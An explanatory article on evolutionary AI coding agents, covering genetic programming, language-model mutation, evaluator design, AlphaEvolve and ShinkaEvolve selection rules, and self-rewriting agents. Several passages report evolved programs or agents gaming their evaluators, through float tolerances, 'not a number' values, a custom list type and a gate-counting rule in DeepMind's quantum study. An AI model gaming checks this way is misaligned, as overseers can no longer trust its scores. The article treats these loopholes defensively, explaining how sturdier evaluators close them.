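# Evolutionary AI agents: systems that evolve programs and rewrite their own code

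## What evolutionary AI agents are

Evolutionary AI agents are systems that improve computer programs by trial and selection. They store a set of programs, make altered copies, test each copy automatically, and make further copies of the ones that score well. In current systems, a language model (a neural network trained on text and code) writes the alterations. Most of these systems work on programs that solve a problem separate from the agent itself, but a few apply the same procedure to the agent's own code.

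An evolutionary AI agent might start with a program that plans a delivery van's route through forty addresses. The first version always picks the nearest unvisited address, and a test measures the total distance as 212 kilometres. A language model receives the code and the score and returns a copy with an added step that swaps two stops whenever doing so shortens the route. This copy scores 197 kilometres, so the system stores it, while another copy crashes and is discarded. After a few hundred rounds, the best stored program may have almost no lines in common with the original.

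The automatic test is the *evaluator*, which researchers in evolutionary computation call the fitness function. The stored programs form the *population* or *archive*. A program chosen to be changed is a *parent*, the changed copy is its *child*, the change is a *mutation*, and a chain of parents and children back to the starting program is a *lineage*. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, define an *evolutionary coding agent* as a system with a task specification and an executable evaluator, a population or archive, one or more language models that write the changes, and a search procedure that chooses which programs to use in later rounds. Asking a chatbot five times in a row to improve a function does not meet this definition, because there is no evaluator and no stored population to select from.

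"Evolutionary intelligence" has no settled meaning. A research group at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, uses the phrase on its *Evolutionary Intelligence* page for biologically inspired self-learning systems in general, including evolutionary algorithms and neural networks. "Self-evolving agent" is almost as broad. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) apply it to any agent that modifies its parameters, context, tools or architecture in response to its own experience to perform better later. Their definition doesn't require a population or selection.

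### Three kinds of system

What the search may alter is a better guide than the name.

| Kind of system | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary coding agent on an outside task | The program that solves the task | The model's weights, the agent's scaffold, the evaluator |
| Self-rewriting agent | The agent's own scaffold | The model's weights, the evaluator and often the outer search procedure |
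| Weight-updating system | The model's weights, or the recipe for training them | The evaluator and often the rules for accepting an update |

*Weights* are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. The *scaffold*, or harness, is the ordinary code around the model: its prompts, tools, memory and control flow. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) divides the literature it covers into updates to the model and updates to the scaffold.

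In the van example, the agent that writes the three-hundredth version is the same one that wrote the first, but it starts from better code. A self-rewriting agent changes the program that reads the task, calls the model and runs the tools, so a change can affect how the agent handles every later task and, in some designs, how it writes the next change. The underlying model is a *frozen model*, meaning its weights stay fixed. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) represents such an agent as a pair (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is the code that may change. It assumes that any given W has a quality ceiling that no scaffold the model could build would exceed. Going past that ceiling would require changing the weights or the architecture, and evolving the evaluation along with them. But the paper also cautions that frozen weights don't prove gains will soon level off, because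 the range of programs the agent can reach may keep expanding.

Some systems fit more than one category in the table. *SIA* (2026) describes one that revises its scaffold until the revisions stop helping and then updates the model's weights. The paper contrasts this system with Hyperagents, which leaves the weights alone but allows changes to the rules by which one agent edits another. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, splits an agent system into a model, a harness, a data system, a trainer and an "improvement mechanism", meaning the procedure that finds weaknesses, proposes changes, evaluates them and installs the successful ones. A system can alter all the other parts while this mechanism stays as its designers left it, so the label "self-improving" doesn't show whether the mechanism ever changes. The survey reserves the term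 recursive self-improvement for systems that can also modify the mechanism.

An agent that only accumulates memories falls outside all three kinds. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, writes small JavaScript programs for skills, tests them and stores them in a library for later use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this kind of self-improvement bounded, because the library grows but the model doesn't change. Gao and colleagues' definition includes changes to memory, and there is a case for this, because a stored skill can alter behaviour as surely as a new line of code. The narrower usage here depends on what the system compares. An agent with a growing memory has more to read on each task, but it does not produce rival versions of itself, score them and continue from the better one. If the agent rewrites the code that decides what goes into its memory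 and tests the new version against the old one, it has become a self-rewriting agent.

### Genetic programming

The loop is much older than language models. Genetic programming, its classical form, evolves programs by random changes. It traditionally stores each program as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips.

Suppose the task is to find a formula that gives the values 0, 2, 6 and 12 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The formula x·x + x fits exactly, but the search has not found it yet. The evaluator squares each formula's error at the four points and averages the results, so a lower score is better. Two formulas in the population are x·x + 1, which scores 1.5, and 3·x, which scores 2.5.

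```
Parent A: x*x + 1      Parent B: 3*x      Child: x*x + x

      +                     *                   +
     / \                   / \                 / \
    *   1                 3   x               *   x
   / \                                       / \
  x   x                                     x   x
```

The first step is *selection*. In the common "tournament" method, the system draws a few programs at random and makes the best of them a parent. *Subtree crossover* then replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch from the other. If the x from parent B replaces the 1 in parent A, the child is x·x + x, with an error of zero. Crossover could just as easily have replaced x·x with the 3, making the child 3 + 1, the constant 4, with an error of 22. *Random mutation* needs only one parent and replaces some part of it with new random material. Changing the multiplication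 in parent A to a subtraction gives x − x + 1, which always equals 1 and has an error of 37.

Harmful cuts like these have a side effect called *bloat*, in which programs keep growing without getting any better. *Genetic Programming, Live* (Reid, 2026) explains bloat as a defence against crossover. If the useless term 0·((x + 2)·(x − 5)) is added to parent A, the formula grows from five nodes to fifteen, and seven of them sit inside the bracket that the zero cancels. A cut at any of those seven leaves the output unchanged, so nearly half of the possible cuts are now harmless. Padded programs therefore have more children that still work, and the padding spreads even though the evaluator doesn't reward it. The usual remedy is "parsimony pressure", a penalty for each node. In Reid's demonstration, a population with no penalty ends up with programs of more than a hundred nodes that fit no better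 than a fifteen-node formula from fifty generations earlier. With the penalty at its maximum, the population shrinks to formulas as small as a single constant.

### What changes when a language model writes the edit

Representing code as a tree already protects the search from the worst kind of random edit. Changing one random character in the line `total = total + price` will usually produce a syntax error, a reference to a variable that does not exist, or a sum stored under a name that no other line reads. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) describes edits at the level of characters as a combinatorial explosion, which is why most genetic programming works with larger pieces, such as a whole if/else block, and treats code as a tree or graph. The child program then at least runs, though it may not do anything useful.

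In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) evolved complete machine-learning algorithms from empty programs, using 65 basic mathematical operations. Each cycle removed the oldest program, drew a random group, copied the best of the group and altered the copy by inserting or deleting an instruction, randomizing a whole function, or changing one argument. Even for a trivial learning task, good algorithms could be as rare as one in a trillion, so the search had to be fast. Each process ran on a single processor core and tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. An experiment typically used 100 to 1,000 processes for five days, for a total of about a hundred billion to four trillion programs. Few tasks outside this setting have a test that can run thousands of times a second. The search did find small neural networks trained by gradient descent.

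A language model can propose much better edits than random mutation. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) proposed using one as the mutation step, on the reasoning that a model trained on successive versions of code can approximate the changes a human programmer would probably make. The model had learned from recorded code changes paired with programmers' messages describing them. One test used a program that reports whether four binary digits contain an odd or even number of ones. When the program had five bugs, random genetic-programming mutation failed to repair it in 100,000 attempts, while the language model succeeded. The low odds of fixing every bug at once explain most of the gap. If a random edit has a one-in-a-hundred chance of fixing any given bug, its chance of fixing all five together is one in ten billion. A model that recognizes what the program is for can correct all five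 in one pass.

That task is easy for a language model because it is a textbook exercise. The paper's main experiment is better evidence. In it, the model evolved Python programs that build walking robots in Sodarace, a simulated world that its original training had not covered, and the search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs.

Language models can also perform crossover. In *Language Model Crossover* (2023), the model is prompted with several parent programs and generates a similar child program. The paper tested one, two and three parents on the Sodarace task, and more parents generally helped. Because the model writes the whole child program, it can reconcile the parents' variable names and structure, which splicing code at random cannot do.

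Modern systems make many kinds of edits. Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits from 121 runs into nine types, including bug fixes, speed improvements, removal of unneeded code and changes to the overall design. The most common type was adjusting a numerical setting, but in one case the model replaced a fourteen-cornered figure with two seven-sided figures, one inside the other. Each run had only 100 iterations, compared with billions in *AutoML-Zero*, because each iteration requires a language model to write code.

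Better guesses have a drawback besides the extra computing they require. A model that proposes what programmers would probably write is presumably less likely to propose what they never would, and the older methods sometimes worked well because their solutions were strange. Reid gives the example of an antenna that an evolutionary algorithm designed for NASA's ST5 mission. It looks like a bent paperclip, outperformed the conventional design, and flew in 2006.

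### A short history

Alan Turing suggested evolving programs in 1950. Lawrence Fogel began doing a version of this in the United States in 1960, which he called evolutionary programming. He evolved finite-state machines, which step between a fixed set of states, to make predictions, using mutation without crossover. Nichael Cramer published the first modern tree-based system in 1985. John Koza patented his method in 1988, and the series of books he began in 1992 established genetic programming as a field. By 2010 he had listed 77 results he judged competitive with human work.

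In 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using genetic programming to evolve the genetic programming system itself, so that its rules for crossover and mutation could also change. Douglas Lenat may have attempted something similar a few years earlier with Eurisko. Schmidhuber later proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile.

Lee Spector took another route, which he named *autoconstructive evolution*, in which each program builds its own offspring. In ordinary genetic programming, an outside procedure cuts and recombines the programs instead. Spector's programming language, Push, keeps data on stacks, including a stack for code, and whatever code remains on that stack when a program finishes running becomes its child. A program's method of reproduction can therefore evolve along with the rest of the program. Earlier artificial-life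 systems such as Tierra did this in a simple form, with programs that copied themselves instruction by instruction and varied only through random mutation. Some self-rewriting agents are similar in that the code being changed also helps make the next change, though a language model with fixed weights writes the changes.

*AutoML-Zero*, in 2020, returned to a fixed search procedure outside the evolving programs. Real and colleagues cite Lenat and Schmidhuber as forerunners but say their own work dropped the requirement that programs improve themselves. They evolved learning algorithms, but those algorithms did not help run the search, so under the classification above the system belongs with those that work on an outside task. *Evolution through Large Models* introduced the language model in 2022. FunSearch followed in 2023, and AlphaEvolve, OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and the self-rewriting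 Darwin Gödel Machine all appeared in 2025.

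## Writing the evaluator and the first program

Before an evolutionary coding agent can start, a person has to supply a problem statement, a first program, a rule about which code may change, an evaluator and a budget. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the user writes the problem statement in ordinary language and the other parts in Python, and the agent cannot modify the evaluator (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*).

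The problem statement goes into the language model's prompt, and small additions to it can matter a lot. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One asks for the smallest set of points in a finite q-by-q grid that meets a certain condition on lines. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q of the grid's q² points. The researchers then added to the prompt that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a constant fraction of that number, and eventually matched it.

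The first program can be very poor. In *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation in a Medical Internet of Things*, Samplawski and Cobb (2026) wanted code to translate a pulse oximeter's readings of blood oxygen into a standard medical record format. Their first program returned an empty record for every input. Google DeepMind (2025) gave AlphaEvolve only a minimal code skeleton for its work on matrix multiplication.

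The kind of program matters more than its quality. Georgiev and colleagues mostly evolved programs that search for a good mathematical object for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, instead of programs that output the object directly. One slow call to a language model then produces a program that searches through millions of candidates, and each new program starts its search from the best object found so far.

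The user also marks the code that may change. In the delivery van example, the model should be able to rewrite the route planner but not the list of addresses or the function that adds up the distance. If the model could edit that function, the easiest way to improve its score would be to make the function return a smaller number without shortening the route.

Budgets vary widely. Samplawski and Cobb's runs lasted 20 generations and cost $0.87 each on average, while a full AlphaEvolve experiment can take thousands of model calls over several days. On one easy inequality, Georgiev and colleagues beat the published bound for a few dollars by running a cheap model many times, but the same model could not find the best constructions for the grid problem. They also found that 20 parallel threads reached a good result much sooner than two, but used more model calls in total.

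### Which problems suit the method

The method suits problems with an automatic, graded test that takes little time and compute. The search will run the test hundreds or thousands of times, and nobody can mark that many programs by hand. A graded test gives a better score to a program that comes closer to the goal, even if the program still falls short.

In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch each other, Georgiev and colleagues got a faster and more successful search by using a graded score based on the distances between the cylinders. A coarser score that only counted the cylinders that touch would treat two that almost touch the same as two that are far apart, so it would not reward the search for bringing them closer.

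A new drug's effect on patients is a poor target for direct search, because each test takes months, and so is the quality of a novel, because no program can measure it reliably. Some mathematical questions are also unsuitable. AlphaEvolve can look for a better packing of spheres, but finding one does not prove that it is the best possible. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did best on problems that could be solved by combining standard ideas in the right way, and they doubt that it is the right tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

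### Packing 26 circles in a square

A standard test problem for these agents is to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The score is that sum. A simple first program places 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a 5-by-5 grid, which scores 2.5. The centre of the gap between four neighbouring circles is 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.1414 from each of their centres, so a 26th circle of radius 0.0414 fits there and raises the score to 2.5414. The published record is about 2.635, so the search must add roughly 0.094 to match it.

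If circle i has its centre at (x_i, y_i) and radius r_i, the evaluator needs these checks:

```
each circle i:     r_i > 0
                   r_i <= x_i <= 1 - r_i          (side walls)
                   r_i <= y_i <= 1 - r_i          (floor and ceiling)

each pair i, j:    (x_i - x_j)^2 + (y_i - y_j)^2 >= (r_i + r_j)^2

score:             r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_26  if every check holds
                   0                       otherwise
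```

There are 325 pairs to compare. The rules are complete, but code that follows them literally would reject the valid 5-by-5 grid. Ordinary computer arithmetic stores most decimals approximately and calculates 0.3 − 0.1 as 0.19999999999999998, so two neighbouring circles with centres at 0.1 and 0.3 and radii of 0.1 appear to overlap.

Tolerating small errors fixes this but lets a program raise its score without finding a better packing. Suppose the evaluator accepts any overlap up to e and lets a circle cross a wall by the same amount. Every radius in a valid packing can then grow by e/2, because touching circles will overlap by exactly e. With 26 circles, the score rises by 26 × e/2 = 13e. At e = 0.001 that is 0.013, which is more than the margin between recent records. Making only the wall check exact doesn't help much. The program can enlarge the circles, then shrink the whole packing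 by about one part in a thousand to fit it back inside the square, and still gain about 0.010.

A safer evaluator uses exact arithmetic. Every number a computer stores in the usual format exactly equals some fraction, and the checks above need only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the evaluator can do them on fractions without rounding. It can also require strict inequalities, so that circles must have a little space between them. The program then has to shrink its circles slightly before submitting them. Taking a billionth off each radius lowers the sum of the radii by only 0.000000026.

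How the checks are written also matters. Computers have a special value called "not a number", and any test of whether it is larger or smaller than another value comes out false. If the code rejects a circle only when it finds a violation, such as x_i < r_i, a circle whose coordinates are "not a number" will always pass. It could have a radius of a thousand and add a thousand to the score. Code that requires every inequality to hold would reject it.

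The last safeguard is an independent checking program, preferably by a different programmer, that receives only the 78 plain numbers describing the packing. This prevents the evolved code from passing the evaluator an object with unusual behaviour. One AlphaEvolve user's program did so by defining a new type of list with a different meaning of "length". Conditions that must hold everywhere need particular care, because a function that must never be negative can dip below zero between the thousand points an evaluator samples.

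### Staged tests, noise and several objectives

Full tests are often too slow to run on every child program. In *staged evaluation*, each program must pass a quick test before it gets the full one. Testing a thousand packing programs for 100 seconds each would take about 28 hours of processor time. If half of them crash or return the wrong number of circles in a one-second trial, the total falls to about 14 hours. The early test should remove only clearly broken programs, because a search method that starts slowly may still produce the best result.

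Some evaluators are noisy, meaning that the same program gets a different score each time. Suppose a route planner makes random choices, so its result varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 kilometres. If the search produces a thousand children that are all equally good, the luckiest will look about 6.5 kilometres better than the average. Averaging 16 runs of each program would cut this to about 1.6 kilometres, but take 16 times as much computation. Rerunning only the promising programs with fresh random numbers before storing them takes less. In circle packing, luck does no harm if the user wants only the packing, since a valid packing stays valid however the program found it, but it does matter if the user wants a program that will do equally well next time.

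Many tasks also have more than one objective. A van route might need to be short and deliver frozen food first. The user can add the two measures with chosen weights, multiply them, or reject any route that fails one of them. The system can instead keep every program that no other program beats on all measures, a set called the Pareto front. AlphaEvolve accepts several metrics, and some participants in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues added secondary metrics as a cross-check, such as the best score among solutions with no violations.

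A program may also do well only on the cases in its test. A planner evolved on a single map of forty addresses may be useless on another. A *held-out test* uses maps that were not used in the search, and the user runs it after the search ends. If the user repeatedly uses it to choose between programs, it becomes part of the search. In the grid problem, Georgiev and colleagues scored each construction on many values of q to find a rule that worked for all of them. Even so, in one experiment AlphaEvolve reproduced a published construction and then improved on it slightly with tricks that happened to work for small primes. The researchers found that showing the system its earlier solutions only for small cases encouraged more general ideas, even though it gave the system less data.

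### Formal proof as an evaluator

An evaluator that tries sample inputs can miss rare failures. A circuit that takes a 25-bit number has about 33.5 million possible inputs. If it fails on 100 of them, 10,000 random tests will miss every failure about 97% of the time. A formal proof covers all the inputs. To use one, the search has to produce a program and a proof that the program meets a written specification, and a proof checker verifies each step.

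Samplawski and Cobb used a theorem prover called PVS in this way. A translation program scored 1 if PVS could prove that every valid oximeter reading would produce a record in the required format, and 0 otherwise. All ten runs succeeded, on average by the fifth generation, and arrived at essentially the same translation. The search didn't need partial credit because an average of 37% of the programs in each run passed.

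Proof matters more in quantum computing, because nobody can yet run the larger programs. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) used teams of Gemini 4 agents to design quantum circuits and prove them correct in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. Each researcher could organize a team's search differently, so this was not a standard evolutionary system, but the teams shared an archive of the best verified circuits, from which new teams could start. By default, a new circuit entered the archive only if it cut the cost by at least 5%.

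The specification for each problem was a Lean file that stated the theorems to prove and left gaps for the circuit, its cost and the proofs. The agents filled the gaps, and a separate verifier rebuilt each submission in a clean environment. It accepted a submission only if the theorems and all the definitions behind them matched the original file, the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones, and the proven cost agreed with the claimed one. The proof could only pass or fail, so the search used the cost as a graded score.

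For four of the five problems, the score to minimize was the number of qubits (the units of quantum memory) multiplied by the number of T gates, a type of operation that takes a lot of resources on error-corrected machines. Multiplying the two penalizes circuits that use a huge number of qubits to save a few gates, or the reverse.

| Task | Baseline cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
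| Arcsin, a subroutine for loading numbers into a quantum state | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290 times |
| Energy absorbed by hydrogen fuel in a fusion reaction | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Light-driven dynamics of a 47-atom molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energy levels of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

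The fifth problem was searching an unsorted list with several queries at a time. The new circuits needed up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries than the best published methods.

The agents made most of the arcsin gain before they used any proofs. Arcsin circuits built from a restricted set of gates can be simulated quickly on an ordinary computer, so the agents first tested circuits that way and reached a cost of 4.15 × 10⁵, about 260 times lower than the baseline. They then switched to proofs in Lean, which allowed a wider set of gates, and cut the cost by another 11%. They could not use simulation for the three scientific applications, which involve hundreds or thousands of qubits.

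A study by Anthropic, Harvard University and QuEra Computing a month earlier relied mainly on automatic tests. According to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*, an evaluator program checked each circuit Claude Mythos 5 designed, and in seven of eight tasks its circuits used fewer qubits and gates than the best published designs. The tests are evidence that the circuits work, but they don't rule out failure on an untested input.

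The Lean proofs establish the resources the new circuits need under the chosen measure, but not that the baselines are the right comparison or that the measure will match the resources needed on real hardware. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) points out that the figures are DeepMind's own and that the company's announcement mentions no independent evaluation. DeepMind did publish its specifications and solutions, so outsiders can repeat the Lean check.

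A proof also doesn't show that the specification states the right goal. In the DeepMind study, some agents exploited the rule for counting one kind of gate, which improved the official score without improving the circuit. The proofs were valid, so the researchers and their agents had to rewrite the specification. Other specifications were stricter than necessary. The one for the 47-atom molecule required correct results even for physically impossible starting states, which may have excluded more efficient circuits.

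The oximeter program is a clearer case. The verified code that Samplawski and Cobb print gives every reading the date 1 January 1970 and assigns it to a patient called "Patient/example". The output format requires a date and a patient but accepts any text for them, and the oximeter's data contains neither. The device can also send an oxygen value of 127, presumably a code for a missing reading, and the program would record it as 127%. The specification covered only the output's format, so the PVS proof does not show that the record is true.

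### How mathematicians used AlphaEvolve

People often discover what they should have asked for only after seeing the first results. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians, all faculty members or senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe, who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months. Some were skilled programmers and others rarely wrote code. Each had a 45-minute introduction, access to a discussion channel with the developers, and an interview after three or four weeks. Together they created more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 per person.

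A typical user described the problem in a few sentences and let an AI assistant draft the first program and evaluator. The user then ran a quick local test, looked at the scores and pictures it produced, and asked for corrections. A second AI tool, called a critique agent, checked the setup for known loopholes. After this check, the user launched a full experiment, and often stopped it early to change something. One representative participant did a series of short runs before starting runs that lasted several days.

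Many of the changes were to the evaluator. One mathematician was looking for a small number of hyperplanes (flat cuts) that would slice every edge in a structure. Scoring by the number of cuts gave the search almost no guidance, because it easily found the obvious solution and after that the score didn't show whether a new attempt was closer to using one fewer cut. The mathematician and a developer discussed giving partial credit for slicing most of the edges. The mathematician worried that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them, and the developer suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions but still favour complete ones.

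Loopholes regularly created extra work. The critique agent caught common ones before launch, but others appeared during the search, and one participant said "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes." Users also had trouble telling dozens of similar experiments apart, and the assistant sometimes damaged the rest of the evaluator when users asked it to change one function.

The study does not give the total hours this work took. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem usually took them up to a few hours, but they knew the system well, and they found that the system always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. DeepMind's in-house specialists had earlier spent months learning which formulations worked, and the developers built that knowledge into the assistant's instructions. The 11 mathematicians also had no strict limits on computing. A researcher paying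 for each run would probably have to do more of the thinking beforehand, since 200 full-length experiments would be far too expensive.

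## Running the search: selection, mutation and diversity

Once the evaluator and the first program are ready, the agent repeats a short loop:

```
archive = [first program, with its score]

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent   = choose_parent(archive)
    examples = choose_examples(archive)
    prompt   = task + parent's code, scores and errors + examples
    edit     = language_model(prompt)
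    child    = apply(edit, parent)
    if the edit does not fit, or the child is a near-duplicate:
        start the next round
    scores, messages = evaluator(child)
    store(archive, child, scores, messages)

return the best program in the archive
```

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) illustrates a round of the search with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an instruction to act as an expert software developer, an earlier program with 79.6% accuracy, the parent program with 86.2%, and finally a request for a new idea. The model's reply expands the network from three main blocks to six and replaces the training method with a variant that discourages large weights.

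The model usually quotes a passage from the parent program and supplies its replacement, which saves output when a file has hundreds of lines. The quotation must match the parent exactly, so one misquoted line makes the edit unusable. When that happens, ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, sends the error back to the model and asks again. A full rewrite makes more sense for short programs or a complete change of method. In the circle-packing experiment in *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), the system asked for a quoted edit 45% of the time, a full rewrite 45% of the time, and a combination of two stored programs 10% of the time. The software checks that a rewrite has left the protected code unchanged.

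The example programs in the prompt give the model ideas to borrow. ShinkaEvolve mixes top scorers with random picks from the archive. AlphaEvolve can also vary the wording of its instructions at random and evolve them in a separate database. Without such variation, a model that receives the same parent several times is likely to suggest much the same edit each time.

### Choosing a parent

Always choosing the best program ignores every other idea in the archive, while choosing at random spends most of the budget on poor programs. A standard compromise gives every program a chance that rises with its score:

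```
p_i = exp(s_i / T) / sum over all j of exp(s_j / T)
```

Here s_i is the score of program i, and T is a setting called the *temperature*. For example, three circle-packing programs might score 2.50, 2.54 and 2.60, with T set to 0.05. Only the differences between scores matter, so the arithmetic is easiest if we subtract the best score from each. The weights are then exp(−2) = 0.135, exp(−1.2) = 0.301 and exp(0) = 1, which add up to 1.436. Dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities of about 9%, 21% and 70%.

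| Temperature | Score 2.50 | Score 2.54 | Score 2.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 21% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 33% | 37% |

At a low temperature the search almost always selects the best program, and at a high one its choice is close to random. The right value depends on the units of the score. In the delivery van example, two programs' routes can differ by 15 kilometres, and at T = 0.05 the program with the longer route would effectively never be chosen as a parent.

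Ranking the programs avoids this problem. One of ShinkaEvolve's rules gives the program ranked r a weight of r^(−α), where the best program has rank 1. With α = 1, the three packing programs are chosen with probabilities of 55%, 27% and 18%, whatever the gaps between their scores. Setting α to 0 makes the draw uniform.

Another ShinkaEvolve rule also counts the children each program already has:

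```
w_i = 1 / (1 + exp(-λ(s_i - median score)))  ×  1 / (1 + children_i)
```

Each program's probability is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. With λ = 10, the setting Lange and colleagues used, and no children yet, the program that scores 2.60 has a 42% chance of being selected. Suppose that it later has four children, the 2.54 program has one and the 2.50 program has none. The chances are then 17%, 32% and 51%, which makes the weakest program the most likely parent. In Lange and colleagues' circle-packing tests, this rule did better than always picking the best program, which made quick progress at first and then levelled off.

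### Why the search needs diversity

A good selection rule can't help if the archive contains only variations on one idea. The simple circle packing from the previous section, a 5-by-5 grid with a small extra circle in one gap, scores 2.5414. The grid circles already touch their neighbours or the walls, so enlarging one generally means shrinking others. A better packing needs an irregular layout, but a first attempt at one might score only 2.45. If the system stores only the best program, it discards this attempt before later edits can improve it.

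*AdaEvolve* (2026) describes a run that reached a score of 2.5414 at the seventh iteration and then stalled until the fifteenth. The system responded by suggesting a numerical optimizer for the circles' positions. The next child used one and scored 2.6095.

**Islands.** Splitting the population into *islands*, groups of programs that evolve separately, can protect unfinished ideas. A strong program can then take over its own island without crowding out programs on the others. From time to time, copies of good programs *migrate* to another island. AdaEvolve arranges its islands in a ring, and each sends its best programs to the next. ShinkaEvolve does not let an island's best program migrate, to keep the islands distinct.

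Islands become alike if programs migrate between them too often, and amount to several short runs if programs hardly ever migrate. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, compared their system with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve migrates programs every 50 generations by default, but the comparison used runs of 180 iterations on three islands, or about 60 generations per island, so programs would have migrated at most once. They shortened the interval to 10 generations. Lange and colleagues list a migration rate of zero for circle packing, so the two islands they used apparently never exchanged programs.

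There is little direct evidence on how much migration helps. In AgenticEvolve, an agent runs each island and can read programs from the others. Peng and colleagues counted 215 submissions made after an agent had read another island's programs, and 169 of them improved the island's best score. However, an island can improve its best score just by copying a better program from a neighbour. Only 29 of the submissions improved the best score in the whole run, and there was no comparison run without migration.

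**MAP-Elites** sorts programs by features other than their score and keeps the highest-scoring program of each type. The user chooses the features and divides each into ranges, which together form a grid. A new program enters the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring program.

For circle packing, the features could be the length of the program and the number of different circle sizes in its packing. After a few dozen rounds, the grid of best scores might look like this:

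| | 1–5 sizes | 6–15 sizes | 16–26 sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 lines | 2.54 | empty | 2.31 |
| 51–100 lines | 2.52 | 2.48 | empty |
| Over 100 lines | empty | 2.50 | 2.60 |

Suppose the next child has 70 lines, uses 20 circle sizes and scores 2.42. It enters the empty cell in the middle row, although most of the stored programs score higher. Another child, with 40 lines and 20 sizes, scores 2.38 and replaces the program that scored 2.31. A third, with 80 lines and three sizes, scores 2.51. That is higher than both of the others, but the system rejects it because its cell already has a program that scores 2.52.

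The features have to reflect real differences between programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples. Both are easy to measure, but adding comments to a program could move it to another cell without changing what it does. Each extra feature also spreads the population over more cells. With ten ranges each, two features make 100 cells and three make 1,000, and a run of 100 or 200 programs would leave most of the 1,000 empty.

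**Rejecting near-duplicates.** ShinkaEvolve checks for copies before it spends anything on testing. A separate model converts the editable part of each program into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content. The system then calculates the cosine similarity between the new embedding a and each stored embedding b on the island:

```
similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)
```

A similarity of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. If the highest similarity is above 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. Lange and colleagues found that rejecting similar programs helped a lot on circle packing, but that the language model's judgement added little. A filter like this could also discard useful programs, because changing one number can greatly affect a program's results while barely changing its embedding. That risk is easier to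 accept when each test takes a lot of time or computation.

### How the main systems differ

FunSearch, Google DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaEvolve, evolves a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines. It uses small language models, gives them little context beyond earlier solutions, and needs millions of attempts. Each test must finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can change an entire file of hundreds of lines in any programming language. According to Novikov and colleagues, it needs only thousands of attempts, partly because it benefits from stronger models and gives them more context.

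AlphaEvolve also mixes models. The original version used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write edits quickly and the slower, more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to supply occasional better ones. AlphaEvolve's database combines ideas from MAP-Elites and island models.

OpenEvolve is open-source software with a similar design. By default, it uses five islands, an archive of up to 1,000 programs, and a grid based on code length and diversity. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open-source system with islands and reports tests with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Anyone can inspect and change these systems' selection rules, which makes controlled comparisons possible.

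#### Choosing between models

ShinkaEvolve learns during the run which of its language models writes the most useful edits. This is a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines: a gambler has to try several machines to find the best one, but each pull on a poor machine wastes money. ShinkaEvolve adapts a method called UCB1, which in its standard form picks the model with the highest value of

```
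average reward + sqrt(2 ln N / n)
```

where n is the number of times the system has used that model and N is the total for all models. The square root is larger for models with few trials, so a poor start doesn't rule a model out. Suppose that after 100 edits, model A has an average reward of 0.30 from 80 edits and model B has 0.20 from 20. Their totals are 0.64 and 0.88, so the next edit goes to model B.

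The reward depends on how much the child improves:

```
reward = exp(max(child's score - baseline, 0)) - 1
```

The baseline is the score of the parent or of the first program, whichever is higher. A child that doesn't beat the baseline gives a reward of zero, however low its score, so a risky attempt that fails carries no extra penalty. Improvements of 1 and 2 points give rewards of 1.7 and 6.4, so one large gain counts for more than two gains half its size. This preference nearly disappears for tiny improvements, where the formula is almost linear. ShinkaEvolve also rescales the rewards to suit the task. Lange and colleagues describe the advantage over an even mix of models as slight in one part of the paper and significant in another.

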